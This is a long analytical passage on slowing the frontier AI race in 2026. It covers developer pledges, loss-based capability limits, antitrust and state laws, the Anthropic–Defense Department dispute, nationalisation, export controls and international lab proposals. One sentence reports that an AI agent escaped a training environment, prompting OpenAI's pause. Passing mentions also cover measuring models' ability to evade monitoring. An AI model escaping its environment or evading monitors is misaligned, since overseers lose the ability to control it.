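Developers who want to slow down together also face a legal risk. Under American antitrust law, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can be an illegal restraint of trade, whatever their motives. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety.

Six days after his essay appeared, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down is an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the industry's request for an exemption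 "a ruse".

Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can publish safety research, give evaluators access or warn each other about attacks without agreeing to sell less. A joint promise not to train models beyond some level would do the most to slow a race, but it is also much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Guidance from regulators might make companies more confident about the milder kinds of cooperation, but it would not necessarily protect such a promise from a private lawsuit.

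A developer could also adopt a limit on its own and hope that others did the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this can work if each firm can see what its rivals are doing and respond quickly. A statutory limit would avoid the problem more reliably, since companies would be following the law rather than each other, but the slowdown would then depend on Congress.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

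Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It is mainly about legislation and proposes a federal law with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he thinks careful developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

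Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it in research to make future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short, and supposes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. If each wait lasted the two to three months that Amodei proposes for the law, the total would be 12 to 18 months, which is much closer to the extra year or two that he said would greatly reduce the risk.

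Even these totals are upper limits. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models to improve capabilities, so a 14-day wait probably delays the next model by less than 14 days. The rule also depends on judgements about which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. For instance, a project to make a model more reliable could serve both safety and capability.

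Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. According to Parekh, it was moved from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve its alignment work. No security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That description is fair for a company in such a race, but six weeks is about a tenth of the year or so that he hoped to gain.

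### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

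A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed a way to measure progress. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that developers would promise not to cross shared limits until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

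Suppose a model processes a sentence one word at a time and estimates the probability of each possible next word. It gives three successive words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so here it is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a probability of 1 would have the lowest possible perplexity, 1.

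Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. OpenAI's published scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for its newest models. These scores must be losses, because perplexity cannot be below 1, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the measure as log-perplexity. Loss therefore fell by about 0.2 between the first fluent chatbot and models that solve open problems in mathematics, so a limit based on loss would have to be specified in hundredths.

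Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. Developers can change the figure by organising training or formatting the test differently. And a limit on loss would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

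oaoage's *Anthropic's Research* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures that illustrate the first drawback. The capability scores are from an index that Anthropic uses.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

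Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A shared limit would require all developers to use the same test, probably on text that none of them had trained on. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would be harder to game than loss alone. Pachocki had also asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about the principle.

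### Commercial motives

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race when he proposed to slow it, and he was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market debut, which took place in November. Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already follows.

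Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which good practices attract talented staff and customers, and rivals then copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests. Mowshowitz also argues that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead a race to the top, which encourages others to race as well.

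Some of Amodei's legislative proposals are hard to explain as self-interest. He wants states to be free, in most areas, to pass laws stricter than the federal one, and he wants companies that comply with regulation to remain liable for the harm they cause. Both proposals would expose Anthropic to costs. The voluntary measures are weaker evidence of sacrifice. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement of the waiting period and the delay. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors did not expect the measures to cost the company much.

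A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader is the first to prefer a pause because it has less to gain from further risk. A leader would therefore be expected to propose a slowdown whether it is sincerely worried or wants to protect its position. Laggards have reason to suspect that it is protecting its position, which makes them harder to persuade.

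### What outsiders can check

The developers' statements differ greatly in how much they commit anyone to.

| Statement | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators | Whether named organisations have access and publish reports |
| Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days | Compliance, but only if evaluators can see internal records |
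| Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | The new start date and, if records survive, the original plan |
| OpenAI would accept shared limits on capability | Nothing until somebody sets a limit |
| OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | Nothing, because the promise includes no test |

Anthropic could also end the 14-day experiment whenever it chose. None of these promises carries a penalty, so a company that breaks one mainly risks damaging its reputation and perhaps losing some of its staff.

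There was no measurable slowdown by early December. METR evaluated public models in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills that matter for AI research were growing fast and had become harder to measure. Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin, in *Anthropic's Rare Release of Loss Curves* (2026), describes the November model as a significant jump beyond Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time.

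Progress might have been faster without the developers' restraint, and a pretraining run postponed from November to January could not yet have affected any finished model. But Kaplan's criticism of using loss as a limit also applies to his own company's delay. A company that postpones pretraining can continue reinforcement learning on its existing models, and the gains from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet show how much a company can achieve without a large improvement in loss. The delay may set capabilities back by less than six weeks.

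### Beyond the American companies

Even if every American developer kept its promises and all of them agreed to a real speed limit, developers elsewhere would still be free to race, so the time the Americans could safely gain would depend on their lead. If they were eight months ahead and slowed to half speed while a Chinese rival continued at full speed, the rival would catch up after 16 months. By then the Americans would have given up eight months of progress, which was their original lead. The total would be the same if they slowed down more gently for longer or more sharply for less time. To gain an extra year or two, they would need to start a year or two ahead.

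Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. By Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The main tool is export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to maintain while the US government seeks cooperation with China on safety. If controls halved the rival's speed in the example, both sides would move at the same pace and the lead would last.

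How well chip controls work depends on how much computing power a frontier model needs, which may be less than many people assumed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Jiqizhixin. A country short of chips could more easily manage one such run than the many experiments that precede it, so controls may slow a rival but are unlikely to stop it.

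Export controls may also make a deal harder to reach. Chinese leaders would have to slow their own developers at the request of a government that openly intends to keep China behind. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Agreement with China is the last of the three steps in Amodei's plan and the only one that no company can begin alone.

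## Nationalisation, regulation and restriction of AI projects

A company can keep a promise to hold back only while it controls its own models, chips and staff. Governments can take away some of that control. They can nationalise AI projects by taking ownership or direct control of them, regulate them by setting rules for how developers work, or restrict them by banning some kinds of work or cutting off supplies such as chips.

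An agreement between developers has four requirements that government involvement could affect. The signatories must have the power to do what they promise. Inspectors must have access to the places where a breach could happen. The parties must be bound by the same rules, so that nobody can escape a limit by moving. A breach must leave the offender worse off. No source lists these requirements together. They are inferences from the race models, and most conclusions about how governments would affect them are also inferences.

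### A national project

The idea of a state-run American project became prominent in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade. He expected alarming demonstrations or accidents to get the national security agencies' attention, and predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

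For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They conclude that if a single department oversees the project, it should probably be the Department of Energy, which has expertise in supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the specialists doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day, so AI companies would do the technical work in a public–private partnership. Investors would keep paying for more capable models in return for a share of the profits from those that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on control, which investors have little reason to fund.

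The project's main aim would be a lasting lead over China. Harris and Harris want it to actively delay Chinese AI development and to carry out offensive operations from the start. They argue that the United States has no real lead until it can stop China from stealing its models.

A state that nationalised AI projects would have more power to keep an international agreement than the companies it replaced, because it could order every laboratory in its project to stop, which no chief executive can do. But it would have taken over the laboratories to win the race. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia in this area seriously. They would accept an agreement only if it relied on technology instead of trust, such as tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown built into chips. In April 2025 they thought this technology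 was years away, but suggested that the project could help to develop it.

Inspectors would see less of the project that Harris and Harris propose. Everyone they consulted agreed that adversaries would notice the energy use of a computing cluster large enough for superintelligence, so a rival could find the site and estimate its size. But the work inside would be secret, and Harris and Harris want to build far from cities, partly so that local records and freedom-of-information requests reveal less. Outside evaluators who publish reports, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit in 2026, would be hard to accommodate there. The proposal does include an oversight team in constant contact with the researchers, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems, but these would keep American officials informed without giving a foreign government any assurance.

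Harris and Harris say their proposed project must be able to halt if there is a serious security breach, controlling superintelligence looks too difficult, or oversight is at serious risk of failing. Two national projects could agree to stop under the same conditions, although each would need to trust the other's account of its own results.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a national project too dangerous to pursue. It rates the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high, and only the risk of misuse as low. These ratings are the institute's own judgements, and it favours an international halt. The agenda still finds three ways a national project could help bring about a halt. It would leave fewer developers to coordinate. Measures to protect models and track chips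 would be useful for a halt as well as a race. And if the project's leaders decided that their strategy was too dangerous, they could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt.

The agenda also includes the question of which safety institutions a national project should inherit from the companies, such as safety teams, model evaluations and promises to take specific precautions once a model shows a specific ability. It recommends improving these in advance, so that the government takes over better versions. This would preserve a company's safety practices more reliably than it would preserve promises to competitors to slow down, since a government could keep the evaluators and still cancel the slowdown.

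### One project or several

Having fewer developers makes an agreement easier only if they do not become too hostile to each other. If two national projects replaced five companies, the number of rival pairs would fall from ten to one, but the two governments might fear each other's success more than the companies did.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives a rough idea of the trade-off between fewer teams and greater enmity. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the risk for a given μ depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. If μ is 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60% risk of disaster. If governments merge them into two national projects and enmity rises to 1, the risk falls only to 50%. If there were three companies to begin with, the same change would raise the risk from 33% to 50%. A merger therefore helps in this model only if the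 number of teams falls by a larger factor than enmity rises.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the same question without a formal model in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain several projects and competition sometimes rewards safety. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western computing power could widen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal models or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, even with a large lead.

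Their best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, though they stress how uncertain this is. A single project could have checks and balances, but these would depend on policy, which is easy to reverse. Competing companies limit each other's power whether or not the government wants them to. If a president orders a single project to pause, the next president can likewise order it to restart, and no independent developer would be in a position to expose a secret restart.

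### Part ownership

In 2026 the American debate turned to public ownership of part of the AI companies. On 5 June, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders had recently argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies. By then senior officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

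In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He thinks both would let officials decide which companies to support and which technical approaches go ahead, and that markets would stagnate. He would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes or general regulation. Someone who wants to slow the race may not mind some loss of innovation. The favouritism Thierer fears is a more serious problem for an agreement, because a company will not trust common rules if the government that applies them owns shares in its rival.

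In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman proposes that the state take over the AI companies without compensation. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty, because a few oligarchs control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, favours a milder option, "public AI", which public bodies would develop as an alternative to corporate models. An international agreement would also have to cover any public developer at the frontier.

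These proposals are mainly about who should hold the power and wealth that AI creates. A new owner could race as fast as the old one, and part ownership might weaken enforcement. If a company can gain 60 by breaking an agreement and the government owns half the company, 30 of that gain belongs to the government, which would also bear part of any fine it imposed. But a large shareholder can appoint directors and demand information, and a government that wanted to keep an agreement could use those rights to learn about a breach early.

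### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A government can pressure a company over its promises without owning any part of it. The best test of this so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute's origins in detail.

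American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, because it did not consider Claude safe for either purpose.

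On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California judge later noted that these threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

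Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The administration also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case under a different law. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

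On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

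Anthropic kept its limits but lost the department's work. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September it was preparing to move all its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If those suppliers accept the terms Anthropic rejected, the department will be able to use their models in ways that Anthropic refused to allow.

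The case also shows that a developer can check little about how a government uses its model once the government has it. The restrictions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see how the department used Claude, and evaluators inside the company would have had the same difficulty.

The dispute was about how the military uses a finished model, whereas a pacing agreement limits what developers build. But the government could use similar tools against a slowdown, such as threatening to exclude a company that delayed a stronger model or trying to compel the work under the Defense Production Act. A company that had promised foreign rivals that it would hold back its models might also look like the kind of unreliable supplier that the appeals court let the department exclude. Developers who want to keep a pacing agreement would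 therefore need their government's consent, or at least its tolerance.

### Laws that make promises enforceable

Regulation leaves the companies in charge but can turn some of their promises into legal duties. Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Congress has not passed a comparable law. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Anthropic has been circulating a milder bill of its own. The draft leaked in October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) covers the reaction.

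| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
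| Anthropic's draft bill | Not law; Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it | Outside evaluators who need no licence, and court orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026; not law | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced AI development |

California's law does the most to make a voluntary promise binding. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it will manage catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for failing to follow that framework. If several companies included the same training limit in their frameworks, each would have a legal duty to keep it. But companies write their own frameworks and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons. A company could therefore lawfully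 drop the limit, although its rivals would find out.

Illinois will give independent inspectors a legal right to audit AI companies, so audits there will not depend on a company's goodwill. The prospects for common rules are less encouraging. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York allows 72 hours. A company can comply with both by meeting the stricter deadline, but no state law can bind a developer in China. The draft that Anthropic circulated would override some state laws, though the company has said that this wording was not precise enough.

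The fines may be enough to make a company file its reports on time, but they would not stop it from racing. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of their revenue. In the lower-risk game between two developers, a penalty had to exceed a fifth of the prize to make caution the better choice. If winning were worth $100 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion.

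The power to block a model would be a stronger sanction. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Ackerman, who is hostile to the bill, says the danger would have to exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. A court hearing would at least prevent the government from blocking a model merely to punish its developer, a reasonable concern after the Defense Department dispute. But in a fast takeoff, convincing evidence of imminent danger might appear only days before the disaster. Amodei later proposed a compulsory waiting period, which avoids this problem because it takes effect before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

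State regulation could also stop applying to AI companies if the federal government took them over. Under long-standing constitutional doctrine, American states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations without the consent of Congress. A laboratory that moved into a federal project would probably no longer have to meet state requirements for frameworks, deadlines and audits.

### Bans and export controls

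A ban is the most direct form of restriction. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to every American developer and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would not need to trust one another's promises to stop, because the law would require each of them to. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Because foreign competitors could continue, a ban in one country can gain only as much time as that country's lead allows. It could also encourage researchers and companies to move abroad, though they would need another country with enough chips, electricity and legal freedom. A US ban could still prepare for a treaty by creating the inspectors, legal definitions and penalties needed to carry it out. If the ban took effect only when China adopted equivalent rules, it would also offer China something in return for its own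 restraint.

Export controls restrict another country's projects without its consent. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Harris and Harris cite the chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who called these controls the main limit on Chinese progress. They also note that Chinese chip companies appeared to be making progress on replacements.

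A US president can loosen chip export controls without anyone else's approval, so foreign governments have little reason to treat either the removal or the continuation of these controls as a lasting promise. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Controls were still in place a year later.

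Controls on advanced chips can make an agreement both easier and harder to verify. They keep the chips with fewer owners and make sellers record who buys them, which makes large projects easier to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says such controls would make the world better prepared for a halt, but warns that they may push companies towards Chinese chips and encourage China to build its own supply chain. If that happened, monitoring devices in American-designed chips would miss much of the computing power that an agreement has to cover. Controls may also lead Chinese engineers to find ways of training models with fewer chips. If controls are used for long enough without an agreement, they could weaken the hardware checks that would make a later agreement possible.

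### How China directs its developers

China's government has more ways to direct its AI companies than the American government does, even where it does not own them. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content and security, and many have had to register their algorithms. According to reports from early 2025 that Harris and Harris collected, DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, local officials phoned recruiters to tell them not to poach its staff, and would-be investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first.

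This influence makes the Chinese state a more useful signatory than any Chinese company. If the state agreed to a limit, it could probably impose it on domestic developers quickly. But the same influence makes a company's promise less valuable, since officials could tell the company to break it and keep quiet. Outsiders could not rely on dissenting staff, rival companies or independent courts to expose a breach. Evidence about Chinese compliance would have to come from foreign inspectors or from hardware.

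On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, ifeng, 2026). An AI law was still only a plan. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, 2026), an essay published that month in the party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This suggests some political support in China for rules on loss of control. A Chinese law could make it easier to agree on common standards, such as tests that a model must pass before its developer uses it for AI research. Whether the law would slow development depends on the standards, which the agency had not yet set.

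### Terms that could outlast a change of owner

The simplest way to make an agreement survive nationalisation is for states to sign it and accept responsibility for every AI project under their jurisdiction, whether private, public or military. The agreement would then still cover a project if a ministry bought it or an army took it over. Under international law, a treaty also continues to bind a state after a change of government, and the state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking it.

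States can still withdraw. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how a halt could survive short-term changes in domestic politics, and says it would have to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Trump took the United States out of that deal in 2018 without needing congressional approval. Suppose each presidential election brings a 20% chance that the winner abandons an AI agreement. The agreement would have about a 33% chance of surviving five elections. If also requiring a vote in Congress cut the chance of withdrawal to 5% per election, its chance of survival would rise to about 77%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much the withdrawal procedure could matter.

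Obligations can also attach to hardware instead of companies. The parties could register large clusters of AI chips and agree on limits and inspection rights that apply to each cluster, whoever owns or rents it. Selling a data centre or transferring it to a defence ministry would not remove these obligations. Limits on computing power become less useful as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations, so the parties would have to lower the thresholds over time. They would also need to agree in advance on who could lower them, because a new government might refuse to reopen the negotiations.

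A succession clause, common in commercial contracts, makes a buyer take on the seller's obligations. In an AI agreement, the clause would have to cover transfers of the model's weights and chips, and perhaps of whole research teams, since a government could take these without acquiring the company. It could also require 90 days' notice before a change of control and allow inspectors to stay throughout. But a contract between companies cannot stop a government from passing a new law or requisitioning a model, so the clause would be dependable only if the government had also accepted it.

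The agreement also needs a rule for what happens if a government takes over a project and sends the inspectors away. If the other parties have to prove that the secret project is breaking the rules, they may find out too late. They could instead treat the loss of access itself as a breach, with an agreed response such as an immediate stop to chip deliveries. A government with legitimate military secrets would dislike this rule and might accept it only if inspectors could check compliance with the limits on AI without seeing anything else.

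## Proposals for a single international AI laboratory

Some proposals would replace rival AI projects with one laboratory that the participating states own jointly. Each state would then need to check only that nobody outside it was doing frontier work, which is simpler than judging how fast and how carefully every rival is working. Because governments would own the laboratory from the start, nationalisation in the usual sense would no longer threaten the agreement. The equivalent danger is that one owner, most likely the host country, takes the laboratory from the others.

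### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a facility with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP of compute. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, suggest the same limit and describe it as about the size of ChatGPT. They add a lower threshold, above which MAGIC or a regulator it certified would supervise the work. Developers of narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could carry on as before.

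MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for equally capable designs that they could prove safe. They would move on to something stronger only after finding one. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody yet knows how to write such a proof, so MAGIC might spend many years doing only research during a worldwide halt.

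Hausenloy and colleagues want the site to be among the most secure on Earth. Sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks. Researchers would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they leaked secrets. They want this security partly because a method for getting more ability out of a small, safer model could also make the largest existing models much more powerful. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big project can keep a secret. It is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

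Any country could join, but membership would not give it access to the research. MAGIC would choose its scientists for their expertise, subject to security checks, and would aim for international balance. Member countries would gain some influence over AI and a share of the benefits. The first benefits would be scientific results from narrow AI, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share. Profits from general-purpose systems might follow if MAGIC judged those systems safe.

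All of this depends on the moratorium on large training runs outside the laboratory. Members would keep a directory of advanced chips, deny chips to countries that did not join, and order cloud companies to block large training runs. They would also have to lower the compute limit as developers learned to do more with less. Without a moratorium, a joint laboratory would be one more competitor. In the earlier example of five companies in the 2013 race model, a sixth team would raise the risk of disaster from 60% to 67%.

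Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether a moratorium is politically feasible. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first stop frontier development at home, then turn their national bans into a treaty. But by then, those countries would already have solved much of the racing problem. The joint laboratory could help sustain an agreement by giving its members something to gain, but it would do little to help countries reach one.

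### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have seriously considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked consultants led by David Lilienthal how the world could control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, concluded that a ban backed by inspections held "no promise of adequate security". It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would do all "intrinsically dangerous" work itself. The authority would control uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as running certain power reactors, under licence.

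A monopoly of this kind makes cheating easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant not run by the Authority is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. If many countries may lawfully enrich uranium, inspectors have to work out what each one intends.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN that June. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change concerned enforcement. The earlier report had deliberately left out this subject to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters, because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could otherwise use it to protect itself or an ally.

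Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that the veto had almost no strategic importance, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

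The order of the steps mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would first survey raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system was working. If the process broke down after the survey, the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets and the United States would have lost very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's order, if the process broke down after the first step, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

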